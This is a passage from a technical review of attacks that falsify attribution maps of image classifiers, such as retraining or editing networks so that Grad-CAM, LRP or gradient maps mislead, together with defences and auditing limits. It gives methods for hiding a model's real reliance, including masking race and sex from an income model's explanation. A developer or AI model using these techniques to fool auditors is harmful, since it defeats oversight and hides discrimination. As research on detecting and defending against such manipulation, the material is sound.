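- For the gradient, the proof works as described.
- For gradient × input, the relevant input values must not be zero, since a zero input gets a score of zero whatever its gradient. A shift of the data can ensure this.
- For ε-LRP, the network must use ReLUs, so that the method is equivalent to gradient × input.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but not that a network of a given size can compute it or that training will find it. Anders and colleagues therefore also retrained image classifiers to approximate such functions. These experiments included integrated gradients, which the theorem does not cover. Neither the theorem nor the experiments covered DeepLIFT.

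A manipulated gradient still describes the model correctly. In the loan example, it shows that the logit would fall steeply if taxes rose and income didn't. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, extend the argument to language models, where researchers often select internal features by observing when they are active and then change them to steer the model. They prove that such observations generally can't determine the effect of a change that takes the model outside the range of its observed activations. But when they switched off a single feature and the output changed, the actual model's gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. Gradients away from the data are therefore useful to someone who plans to intervene there, but they can mislead someone who wants to know how a bank treats its real applicants.

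### What an extension to DeepLIFT would require

The theorem doesn't carry over to DeepLIFT on ordinary deep networks because it controls only the logit and its gradient at real images. Rescale's multipliers also depend on every hidden unit's activation on the reference, so two networks can have the same logit and gradient at an image but different DeepLIFT maps.

DeepLIFT equals gradient × input in a ReLU network without biases when the reference is zero, but the theorem doesn't establish that the manipulated classifier can be such a network.

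When the data obey an exact linear relation, however, an attacker can change DeepLIFT's scores in a network of any depth without changing the predictions on real images. If a·x = b for every real image, the attacker can add λ(a·x − b) directly to the logit. This term is zero on real images, but the Linear rule adds λaᵢΔxᵢ to the score of input i.

If a greyscale medical scan is stored as a colour image, its red, green and blue values are equal at every pixel. An attacker can therefore add any multiple of red minus green to a logit, with a different multiple for each pixel, without changing the model's predictions on such scans. With a grey or black reference, this shifts a pixel's red and green scores by equal amounts in opposite directions. The changes cancel if the software adds up the signed scores of the three colours, but if it adds their absolute values, as Anders and colleagues did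 for their maps, the attacker can highlight any pixel that differs from the reference. Subtracting the mean across classes won't remove the effect if the attacker changes only one class's logit.

For a curved manifold, the attacker would need a nonlinear function q that is zero on the manifold. Adding λq to the logit changes the DeepLIFT score of pixel i by λC(xᵢ→q), and these changes add up to −λq(x⁰). If the reference x⁰ lies on the manifold, the total stays the same. A blurred or uniformly grey reference is probably off the manifold, so the attacker could change the total too.

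There seems to be no published proof of a general theorem for DeepLIFT. Such a proof would have to show that a network can compute functions q whose contributions add up to any chosen map, except at pixels equal to the reference, which always get zero. It would have to specify the layers and the DeepLIFT rule, because the contributions depend on both. It would also have to bound the prediction errors, because a ReLU network can usually only approximate a function that is zero on a curved manifold, and a large λ magnifies the error.

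## Retraining an image classifier to give false maps

The theorem about the data manifold doesn't show how to find a manipulated classifier, so for deep networks, researchers look for one by ordinary training. They take a trained classifier and train it further with the added goal of making its attribution maps look a certain way. The retrained classifier can give false maps even for images the attacker has never seen, whereas an attacker who changes images has to start again for each new one.

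### A loss with two terms

The retraining attacks minimise a loss of the form

L(w) = P(w) + λ · (1/N) Σ ‖h_w(x) − h\*(x)‖²

Here w are the network's weights, and P(w) grows when the predictions get worse. h_w(x) is the attribution map of image x, h\*(x) is the map the attacker wants, and the sum runs over N images. The number λ sets how much accuracy the attacker will give up for a better match. Some attacks replace the squared distance with another penalty on the map.

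The search for new weights doesn't require replacing ReLU with a smooth function, because changing the weights directly changes the gradient map. For example, if S = v · ReLU(ux) and the unit is on, the gradient with respect to x is uv regardless of the value of x, and doubling v doubles it.

Retraining can also change what the model relies on. Suppose a logit is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the two pixels always have the same value, so predictions depend only on w₁ + w₂. If the weights start at (1, 0) and the attacker penalises attribution to x₁, training moves the weights to (0, 1) without changing any prediction. With both pixels at 1 and a reference of zeros, the DeepLIFT scores also move from (1, 0) to (0, 1). But the new map is correct, because the retrained model uses x₂. To show that a map is false, an experimenter has to check that the model's reliance on the pixels did not change along with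 the map.

### Uninformative maps and swapped maps

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained three convolutional ImageNet classifiers: VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. Each attack targeted either Grad-CAM or LRP maps of a late convolutional layer. They used the ordinary classification loss for P.

Three of their attacks make the map uninformative. Two have the same aims as the top-k and mass-centre attacks on images. The third, the location attack, makes the map highlight a frame around the edge of every image.

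A fourth attack swaps the maps of two classes. Heo and colleagues built images that contained both African elephants and fire trucks. They then trained the network so that its map for "elephant" resembled the original map for "fire truck", and vice versa. This is more dangerous than making every map highlight the frame. A user may well become suspicious of that pattern, but a map that highlights a fire truck looks like an ordinary explanation.

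The table gives the percentage of test images on which each attack succeeded against the method it targeted. The test set had 10,000 images for the first three attacks and 200 for the swap. The swap's two figures are for the elephant map and the fire truck map.

| Attack and target method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Location, LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
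| Top-k, Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Top-k, LRP | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Mass-centre, Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Mass-centre, LRP | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Swap, Grad-CAM | 1.0 / 70.0 | 76.0 / 87.5 | 4.0 / 0.0 |
| Swap, LRP | 94.5 / 95.0 | 34.0 / 31.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

These percentages depend on thresholds that Heo and colleagues chose by looking at example maps. For the location attack, a map counts as a success if its mean squared distance from the wanted map is at most 0.2. The wanted map is 1 in the frame and 0 inside it, so a map with the value 0.5 everywhere would score 0.25. The 97.3 per cent for Grad-CAM on ResNet50 therefore includes some fairly loose matches, though the published examples show highlighted frames.

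The threshold for the swap is stricter. The new elephant map's rank correlation with the old fire truck map must exceed its correlation with the old elephant map by at least 0.5. This strictness may partly explain the near-zero results for DenseNet121, since some of its maps had visibly changed. Heo and colleagues also suspect a link with the network's complexity, but three networks are too few to establish one.

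### The cost in accuracy

The retrained networks lost between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points of top-1 accuracy, with an average loss of about 1.6. Top-5 accuracy, which measures how often the right label is among the network's five highest-ranked labels, fell by at most 1.6 points. In the 97.3 per cent case, ResNet50's top-1 accuracy fell from 76.1 to 74.2 per cent.

A retrained network can have similar accuracy to the original but make different predictions, because the classification loss rewards correct labels rather than agreement with the old network. The VGG19 swap aimed at LRP worked on about 95 per cent of the test images and lowered the network's overall accuracy by only 1.1 points. But accuracy on fire trucks, one of the two classes under attack, fell from 94 to 78 per cent. Heo and colleagues consider the class results close to the originals given only 50 images per class, though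 eight more errors in 50 is a noticeable change.

Anders and colleagues constrained the predictions more strictly. Their P is the squared difference between the old and new networks' outputs, so it penalises any change in the scores, even if the label stays the same. The target map for every image was a picture of the number 42. They retrained small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a VGG16 on CIFAR10, and manipulated the maps produced by the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and LRP.

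On test images, the new maps had an SSIM of about 0.8 with the picture of the number, which is good evidence that they look alike. Anders and colleagues report that accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. That is fair for the two greyscale datasets, where accuracy fell by at most 0.24 points, but on CIFAR10 it fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points, from 92.47 per cent to between 91.53 and 92.08. The output probabilities also changed much more on CIFAR10, with a mean squared change of up to 0.009, compared with at most 0.0002 on Fashion-MNIST. According to the theorem, the maps can be manipulated without changing the classifier's outputs on real images at all, but the experiments came close to this only on the simpler datasets.

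### Did the model's reasoning change?

Heo and colleagues used a deletion test to check whether retraining had changed what the network relied on. They tested a DenseNet121 before and after the top-k attack on Grad-CAM, perturbing parts of 10,000 images in three orders: by the original network's map, by the manipulated network's map, and at random. They then compared how far the scores fell.

When the test followed the original map, the two networks' scores fell almost identically, so the manipulated network still depended on roughly the same parts of the image as before. When it followed the false map, both networks' scores fell less than with a random order. This is expected, because the attack lowers the attributions of the important pixels, so the test reaches them late.

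This is good evidence that the map became false while the model's reasoning stayed much the same. However, it covers one network and one attack, and deletion tests have the known weakness that the altered images don't resemble the training data. Heo and colleagues also retrained an income classifier so that race and sex disappeared from its LRP explanation, while its accuracy stayed essentially the same. They didn't run the deletion test on that model. It may still discriminate in the same way, or it may now rely partly on other features that correlate with race and sex, as in the example of the two pixels.

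A test by Heo and colleagues suggests that a regulator could detect such a manipulation with only the model and some images, by comparing the model's map with a random order. The false map did worse than chance. Heo and colleagues nevertheless argue that detection requires the original model or the training data. A simpler check, adding random noise to the weights, didn't expose a manipulated ResNet50. The noise affected its accuracy about as much as the original's, and the false maps remained. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist attacks on its predictions, didn't prevent the location attack.

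### Transfer between methods

An auditor might compute a second kind of map as a check, but this helps less if an attack on one method also affects the others. Heo and colleagues found that the effect on other methods varied greatly. On ResNet50, the location attack aimed at LRP also succeeded against Grad-CAM on 42.1 per cent of images and against the gradient at the same layer on 81.1 per cent. The location attack aimed at Grad-CAM succeeded against LRP on only 0.8 per cent of images and against the gradient on none.

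Attacks aimed at LRP generally carried over to Grad-CAM more than the reverse. One exception was the mass-centre attack on VGG19, which worked against LRP on 66.3 per cent of images when aimed at Grad-CAM, but against Grad-CAM on 49.9 per cent when aimed at LRP. On ResNet50, the swap attack aimed at LRP worked far better against Grad-CAM, at 90.5 and 75.0 per cent, than against LRP itself. Heo and colleagues attribute the carry-over to all three methods using gradients in some form, but they do not explain the asymmetry.

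Bhalla and colleagues repeated this kind of attack on ResNet18 networks in 2023. They targeted only the gradient, training the networks so that it highlighted the top-left corner of every image, and accuracy was the same as with ordinary training. The maps from Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad also became uninterpretable.

The SmoothGrad result is surprising because Heo and colleagues had found this method much harder to fool. When they applied the location attack to the gradient of VGG19, the SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly false only after the network had lost about 10 percentage points of top-5 accuracy. They concluded that methods which combine gradients from many points are more robust. But an attack aimed directly at SmoothGrad might have reduced accuracy less. When Anders and colleagues targeted integrated gradients, which also averages over many points, they lost less than one percentage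 point of accuracy on CIFAR10. The later studies used easier tasks than ImageNet, so the loss of accuracy may depend on the dataset as much as on the averaging.

### Editing the network instead of training it

Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, changed Grad-CAM maps without retraining the network. They gave a VGG-16 network an extra activation map containing the picture they wanted Grad-CAM to show, and made both its values and its gradient so large that it dominated Grad-CAM's weighted sum. In the simplest versions, the extra activation map is the same for every image, so it adds a constant amount to the next layer, and a change in that layer's bias cancels it.

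The edited networks showed a blank map or a smiley face for every image, and their accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.6 per cent. Another version produced a different meaningless map for each image, which makes the manipulation harder to notice from the maps alone. Hidden triggers can also make false maps appear only for certain inputs. The approach's main weakness is that most versions add visible parts to the network's architecture, which anyone inspecting the code could find. Viering and colleagues expect that an attacker could hide similar changes in the spare capacity of an unmodified architecture, but they didn't demonstrate this.

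The simplest versions would not work on DeepLIFT. An activation map that is the same for every image is also the same for the reference, so its difference from the reference is zero and DeepLIFT assigns it no contribution. The version with varying maps adds a tiny, rapidly changing function of the image to the scores. A rule based on differences would limit that function's total contribution to the same tiny amount. However, Captum uses the ordinary gradient for operations without a DeepLIFT rule, and Viering and colleagues deliberately made this gradient very large, so Captum's DeepLIFT map could still be false.

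### How far the results apply to DeepLIFT

None of these experiments attacked DeepLIFT. The LRP results provide only limited evidence about it, although the two methods are closely related. DeepLIFT matches only LRP's basic ε rule, and only in special cases. Heo and colleagues used that rule only in the fully connected layers, and in the convolutional layers they used one that treats positive and negative contributions differently. Anders and colleagues used a mostly positive version of LRP, which hardly responds to a network's later layers. DeepLIFT's maps could therefore react differently to retraining.

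The successful attack on integrated gradients is more relevant to DeepLIFT, because both methods use a reference and their maps usually correlate highly on ordinary networks. Retraining could weaken that correlation, though.

An attack on the plain gradient doesn't necessarily change DeepLIFT's scores, since two functions can have opposite gradients at the same point and still get the same DeepLIFT score, as in the earlier one-input example.

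An attacker could also put DeepLIFT's own map into the loss. The Rescale rule is arithmetic on weights and activations, so backpropagation can calculate how the map changes with the weights. This attack would probably work, at least for targets that avoid pixels equal to their reference. DeepLIFT always gives those pixels a contribution of zero, so with a black reference, no retraining could make the map show a number on the black background of a digit. Summation-to-delta is a weaker obstacle because it fixes only the total of the contributions. The reference usually isn't among the images whose predictions the loss is meant to preserve, so the attacker can also change the total by changing the output there.

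### Later tests

There seems to be no published attack of this kind. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers. Its table of attacks names DeepLIFT only for attacks that change the image, although the table shortens some lists of methods. The survey also lists, as a defence, *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022), which addresses the attack by Heo and colleagues and includes DeepLIFT in experiments on MNIST and small medical images. This defence is one of a group of methods that certify that no false explanation exists within a given range of inputs or weights, which makes the paper the closest known test of DeepLIFT against changes to an image classifier's weights.

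In *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, Arreche and Abdallah (2025) tested DeepLIFT, LRP and integrated gradients against a deceptive model, but they used classifiers that detect intrusions in network traffic, not image classifiers. They paired a classifier that relied heavily on one feature with another that had an added random feature, and checked whether the explanations could be misled. They report high robustness for this group of methods. However, the deception was designed to attack LIME and SHAP, which query a model with altered inputs. DeepLIFT doesn't work that way, and nobody trained the models to distort its scores, so the result is only weak evidence about how it would withstand the attacks described here.

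Other researchers have extended model manipulation to feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that show what a unit in the network responds to. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) reports that an attacker can replace these images with ones of their choice, with a small loss of accuracy. The manipulation sometimes also changed which real images activated a unit most strongly, but a broader sample of strongly activating images often revealed the unit's original role.

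The 2025 and 2026 attacks on vision transformers' attribution maps, such as those by Pesce and colleagues and by Babadi and Karimipour, change the image. No published study seems to have retrained a vision transformer to give false attribution maps, although the retraining loss isn't specific to convolutional networks. Transformers may also give an attacker an additional way to manipulate DeepLIFT maps. Captum applies plain gradients to some of a transformer's operations, so an attack on those gradients would directly alter part of the map.

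## Defences and what they cost

Most defences protect an attribution map against altered images, and few deal with an altered model. Some change only how software computes the map, while others retrain the classifier or add a mathematical guarantee. Researchers have tried very few of these defences on DeepLIFT.

### Smoothing the explanation

SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of an image, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps:

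R = (1/N) Σₙ h(x + εₙ)

Here h is the attribution method and εₙ is the noise in copy n. Nielsen and colleagues describe the averaging as a way to make noisy maps clearer. It also makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to change the average of many maps instead of a single map. It usually takes 10 to 50 copies, so it needs 10 to 50 times as much computation as one map.

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* proposes an alternative that needs less computation. The classifier keeps its ReLUs for predictions, but the software computes the map on a copy of the network that uses softplus with a small β, around 1. This takes one forward and one backward pass. The curvature bound described earlier is proportional to β, so a small β limits how far an attack can turn the gradient.

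For a network with one layer, S = ReLU(w·x), the two methods are equivalent:

average over ε of ∇S(x − ε) = ∇S_β/‖w‖(x)

The right side is the gradient of the softplus version, with sharpness β/‖w‖. The noise acts along the direction of w and has the density

p(ε) = β / (exp(βε/2) + exp(−βε/2))²

which is close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.7/β. The slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, so its average over the noise is the probability that the unit is on. For this distribution, that probability equals the slope of softplus. The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks, although the two methods gave similar-looking maps there.

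For manipulated images, lowering the softplus parameter β restored a map close to the original for all six methods in the study, and increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. An attacker who knows about the defence can target the smoothed map directly. In 100 such attacks, the smoothed maps ended up further from the attacker's target than unsmoothed maps did, and the changes to the images were as visible or slightly more visible. SmoothGrad and softplus smoothing worked about equally well.

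*Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (Wang and Kong, 2024) reports less encouraging results from a later test, which attacked smoothed maps of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For an ordinary network, smoothing raised the Kendall correlation between the maps before and after the attack from 0.17 to 0.38 for integrated gradients, but only from 0.15 to 0.17 for the gradient. For networks already trained to have stable maps, smoothing barely changed the correlation or slightly lowered it. The smoothing noise was weak, at most about 0.009 per pixel value if spread evenly, which may explain part of the result.

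Neither study smoothed DeepLIFT maps. Doing so would be easy, but softplus smoothing would change the sum of the contributions. In the earlier max example at (1, 0.99), with β = 10 and a reference of zeros, they would add up to 0.995 instead of 1, because they explain the softplus copy of the network. The gap could be larger in a deep network. If the user instead averages DeepLIFT maps over noisy copies of the image, the contributions add up to the average output on those copies minus the output at the reference. DeepLIFT SHAP already averages over references, but Pesce and colleagues still changed its maps.

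### Projecting the map onto the data manifold

Smoothing does little against a model like the bank's, whose weights are misleading everywhere. For this case, Anders and colleagues proposed splitting the gradient at each image into a part that runs along the data manifold and a part that leaves it, and keeping only the first. The new map is P∇S, where P is the projection onto the directions along the manifold.

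The projection cancels the manipulation because two models that agree on every real image have the same slope along the manifold. Their gradients can differ only in directions perpendicular to it, which P removes. In the loan model, the vector (0, 0.4, −1) is perpendicular to the manifold, since taxes are always 0.4 times income. Projecting the original weights, (0.9, 0.1, 0), gives about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). Projecting the manipulated weights, (0.9, 400.1, −1000), gives the same result, so gender again has by far the largest weight.

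For images, P has to be estimated from data. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. The CIFAR10 images were too far apart for this, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and took the directions from its decoder. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs. They said the same step would be computationally demanding and difficult for ImageNet, and left it to future work.

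The projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked very similar, and they were less noisy than ordinary maps. Anders and colleagues then retrained a network to falsify the projected maps. On Fashion-MNIST, these maps resembled the attacker's target much less than unprojected maps did after the same kind of attack. The theory predicts this, because an attacker can change the slope along the manifold only by changing predictions on real images. However, the protection depends on how accurately P is estimated.

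Projection also discards true information about the model. The manipulated loan model's output changes sharply with a small error in the recorded taxes, but the projected map no longer shows this. Projection does not address altered images either, because the gradient can also change direction sharply between two real images.

The experiments covered the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and LRP, but not DeepLIFT, and the cancellation argument fails for DeepLIFT in general. The two small networks that Sundararajan and colleagues used to criticise it have the same output for every input but different Rescale scores. If the data fill the whole plane, projection removes nothing, so the scores still differ.

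### Training the classifier for stable maps

A developer can also train the classifier so that its maps are harder to move. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, do this by making the gradient resemble the image. If the map looks like the image and the image hardly changes, the map can't change much either. With g for the gradient of the correct class's logit, the triangle inequality gives

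max ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ 2 · max ‖g(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ + ε

where both maxima run over all changes δ no larger than ε. Training tries to reduce the right side.

Resemblance alone would be a poor goal. A logit equal to half the sum of the squared pixel values has a gradient identical to the image, yet it contains no information about the class. The training loss therefore also compares the image with g′, the gradient for the highest-scoring wrong class:

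L = log(1 + exp(d(g, x) − d(g′, x)))

The distance d is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between a gradient and the image. The loss L falls as the correct class's gradient moves closer to the image and the wrong class's gradient moves away. At each step, the method searches for a nearby image that makes L large, then adjusts the weights to reduce L and the ordinary classification loss on that image. Since L depends on angles, the method reduces the right side of the bound only indirectly.

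The table shows results for CIFAR-10, in per cent. The first two columns compare integrated gradients maps before and after the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues. For comparison, the table also includes adversarial training against attacks on the label.

| Training | Kendall correlation | Top-k overlap | Accuracy | Accuracy when attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.17 | 40.25 | 95.26 | 0.00 |
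| Adversarial | 72.27 | 69.00 | 87.32 | 44.07 |
| Alignment | 91.76 | 92.90 | 89.84 | 37.58 |

Alignment made the maps much more stable but lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. The benefit varied with the dataset. On photographs of house numbers, top-k overlap rose only from 60.43 to 61.37 per cent, and on flowers, adversarial training did slightly better on this measure. When Singh and colleagues tried attacks that aim for a chosen map, the Kendall correlation with the original map was 65 per cent with alignment and 36 per cent with adversarial training. They didn't test DeepLIFT, but top-k overlap for GradSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, rose from 4.5 to 48.31 per cent.

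Many training methods have followed, most of which penalise sharp changes in the gradient. Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate that training with such explicit penalties takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training. Their own method, from May 2026, instead uses a larger learning rate, which tends to push the weights away from solutions where the loss curves sharply. They prove that, under idealised conditions, this also reduces the expected curvature with respect to the pixels. The method made gradient-based maps more stable in ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 with almost no extra computation, although the explicit penalty gave the highest accuracy. They tested DeepLIFT only on the small Imagenette dataset, so the result still needs to be confirmed on a full-size classifier.

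The benefit of a larger learning rate often doesn't extend to maps made from a transformer's attention weights. The softmax in an attention layer forces the weights to add up to one, and a larger learning rate lets them concentrate on fewer patches, so an attacker can move them further. Replacing softmax with attention that lacks this constraint restored the benefit, but Mehrpanah and colleagues offer that as a check on their explanation, not a finished solution.

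### Guarantees from random noise

All of these results depend on how hard the attacker tried. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that a particular property of the attribution map will stay the same under any change to the image smaller than a certain size.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify one pixel at a time. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and compute a map for each. For every pixel, they count how often it is among the top K per cent. If it falls on the same side of that line with a probability above τ, they certify it as important or unimportant, and otherwise they abstain. The majority answer for a certified pixel can't change as long as the change to the image is shorter than

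R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹(τ) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share τ of the curve below it. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, Φ⁻¹(τ) is 0.67 and R is 0.10. Altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap so much that a shift of length R can reduce a share of 75 per cent to no less than 50 per cent, which keeps the majority intact. Because the probability comes from 100 samples, the guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence, not certainty.

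R is the length of the whole change, and 0.10 is very small. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a change of that length alters each value by about 0.00026. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a fifteenth of one brightness level out of 256. An attack that changes every value by eight levels, as Ghorbani and colleagues allowed, has a length of about 12.

Anani and colleagues applied the procedure to 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. In pixel-level maps, they could certify the most pixels with RISE, which covers random parts of the image and averages the effects, followed by LRP. They could certify almost none with integrated gradients or gradient × input. The procedure works with any attribution method, but they didn't test DeepLIFT. Its close relation to integrated gradients and gradient × input suggests that few of its pixels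 could be certified.

Wang and Kong give a guarantee for the whole map. They average maps over random points in a ball around the image and derive a lower limit on the cosine between the averaged maps before and after an attack:

cos ≥ ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + a²)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the averaged map and a is the most the map can change, which depends on how much the balls around the two images overlap. They computed the limit for integrated gradients, which took about 15 seconds per ImageNet image. For changes of length 0.5, the highest limit was 0.64 on MNIST, for a network trained to have stable maps, and 0.30 on ImageNet. A cosine of 0.30 is an angle of 72 degrees, so even with the guarantee the map could change almost completely.

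The formula is correct for a change at right angles to the map, but a change that also shortens the map can turn it further than the formula allows. If a is half of ‖h‖, the formula gives a minimum cosine of 0.89, but the cosine can fall to 0.87. At the ImageNet figures, a is more than three times ‖h‖, which is enough to reverse the map. The theorem as stated therefore seems to need a further condition. None of 200,000 attacked MNIST images broke the limit, but a certificate is meant to hold without relying on such tests.

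*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) addresses a different attack, in which the attacker changes the predicted label while trying to keep the explanation looking normal. The method works only for ensembles that classify many random subsets of the features and take a vote. A feature's score reflects how often the ensemble predicts the winning label from subsets containing that feature. To change the result, an attacker has to change the predictions on subsets that contain altered features, which tends to raise those features' scores. If altering at most T features changes the label, the method guarantees that a minimum number of them will appear among the e highest-scoring features, however large the alterations are.

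The scores take almost no extra computation once the ensemble has voted, but the certificates used 10,000 subsets per input. Wang and Jia tested them on film reviews and news articles, and also describe a use against adversarial patches in images. The guarantee does not cover manipulations that change the map but not the label.

### Which attacks each defence covers

| Defence | Altered images | Altered model | Tried on DeepLIFT |
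|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad and softplus smoothing | Yes | Not designed for it | No |
| Tangent-space projection | Not designed for it | Yes | No |
| Alignment training | Yes | No | No |
| Larger learning rate | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pixel certificates | Very small changes | No | No |
| Cosine certificates | Small changes, with the reservation above | No | No |
| EnsembleSHAP | Only if the label changes | No | No |

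The third column is marked "No" because the developer applies the defence. Training for stable maps protects an honest developer's classifier from outsiders, but a dishonest developer can skip it. A certificate for an altered model would show only that its false map is stable. The retraining experiments described earlier gave mixed results for SmoothGrad.

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* addresses attacks that alter the model and tests DeepLIFT, but only on small images. There seems to be no published defence for DeepLIFT maps of a large photograph classifier when the classifier's owner is the attacker.

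### Is a more stable map less faithful?

A blank map never changes, so perfect stability is easy to get and worthless. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, start from this point and ask whether a moderate gain in stability must also cost faithfulness. They measure unfaithfulness, or infidelity, as

average over I of [I·R − (S(x) − S(x − I))]²

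where I is a change to the image that matters to the user. The map predicts that the change will lower the logit by I·R, and the formula compares this with the actual drop.

Smoothing can make an explanation both more stable and more faithful, as a single ReLU shows. If the input changes of interest are +1 and −1, equally often, the gradient at x = 0.1 is 1 and has an infidelity of 0.405, while the best score, 0.55, has an infidelity of about 0.20. At x = −0.1 the gradient is 0, its infidelity is again 0.405, and the best score is 0.45. A smoothed slope that moves from 0.55 to 0.45 between these points changes by only 0.1, while the gradient changes by 1, and the smoothed slope has lower infidelity at both points.

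Too much smoothing has the opposite effect. The earlier function ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) has a slope of 1 at x = 1, but its average slope over very wide noise approaches −0.5, which has the wrong sign. For extremely small changes, the plain gradient is the most faithful score, so smoothing can only make it worse. For the single change from the image to the reference, DeepLIFT's multipliers have an infidelity of zero because of summation-to-delta, but this does not show how faithful they are for any other change.

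Results are mixed on whether smoothing makes explanations less faithful. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites work in which averaging over a region sharply reduced faithfulness, but also a proof by Yeh and colleagues that smoothing can increase it under certain assumptions. In *Is your explanation stable?* (2022), a method that approximates the median of many noisy maps left faithfulness about the same on ordinary images and raised it considerably on noisy ones. Wang and Kong found that smoothing integrated gradients barely changed its ability to locate the right object in a grid of images, with scores of 0.409 and 0.402. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) reasonably argues that the right balance depends on the task.

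The objection is strongest when a map is stable because it barely depends on the model. When Anani and colleagues computed gradient and guided backpropagation maps at the last layer of a ResNet-18, they could certify most of the pixels, but the maps were nearly constant grids that located objects no better than chance. Softplus smoothing may cause a mild form of this problem. With a small β, gradient maps resembled those of guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP, which depend little on a network's later layers. A user who smooths a map heavily should therefore repeat the weight-randomisation test on the smoothed version.

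Training for stability changes the classifier as well as the map. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that a very stable map can still highlight a misleading region, and adds a training term that favours explanations that match the right features. The resulting loss has one term for predictions and one for maps, the same form as the loss that Heo and colleagues minimised to produce false maps. A better-looking map after such training could mean that the network now relies on the right features, or only that its map has changed. A deletion test or a planted cue can help to tell which.

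## What a map can and cannot show a user or an auditor

An attribution map depends on an image, a model and a piece of software, and anyone who controls one of the three can change the map. Its value as evidence depends on who controls them and what those people want the reader to believe. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) separates cooperative situations, where everyone wants an accurate explanation, from adversarial ones, where the provider and the reader have opposing interests. The paper classes debugging as cooperative, medical diagnosis as partly cooperative, and a disputed loan as adversarial.

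| Situation | Controls the image | Controls the model | Controls the software | What the map is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer debugging a model | Developer | Developer | Developer | A source of ideas to test |
| Doctor reading a scan | Hospital | Vendor | Vendor | A pointer to a region worth a second look |
| Online service that accepts images from the public | Possibly an attacker | Service | Service | Little, unless the map is stable under small changes |
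| Regulator who receives finished maps | Company | Company | Company | Almost nothing as evidence of fairness |
| Regulator with access to the model | Regulator | Company | Regulator | A lead to check by testing the model |

### Developers looking for faults

Developers have no reason to falsify their own maps. Their main risk is missing a fault, especially if they look at only a few maps. SpRAy computes maps for many images and groups similar maps into clusters. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) credits it with exposing a classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. A person still has to decide whether an unusual cluster shows a fault.

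SpRAy can also cluster the attribution scores of a deeper layer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that two cues, such as a background texture and a colour cast, can occupy the same pixels. A heatmap can't separate them, but different channels of a deep layer may. The study uses LRP, but DeepLIFT also scores hidden units, so its scores could be clustered in the same way.

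An ordinary heatmap cannot highlight a cue that is missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier trained on images with a planted red patch, which mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM couldn't show the patch because the photograph didn't contain it. Tracing the error to the most influential training image, and then to the pixels within it, revealed the patch. DeepLIFT could in principle score the patch's absence if the reference image contained the patch, but a developer would choose that reference only after suspecting the patch.

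Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied users who do not suspect a spurious cue. They planted such cues in datasets, confirmed that the models relied on them, and tested three kinds of explanation: attribution, concept-based methods and rankings of training images. They doubt that any of these reliably exposes an unsuspected cue. The success with the red patch may therefore not carry over to subtler cues.

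### Doctors reading a vendor's maps

The evidence that attribution maps help doctors is weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, found that 37 of its studies (72.5 per cent) used attribution methods. Doctors generally rated the maps as understandable and trustworthy, but results were less favourable in the more rigorous studies, which measured diagnoses instead of opinions. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction, and when the explanations led surgeons to change their minds, the change was wrong 31 per cent of the time.

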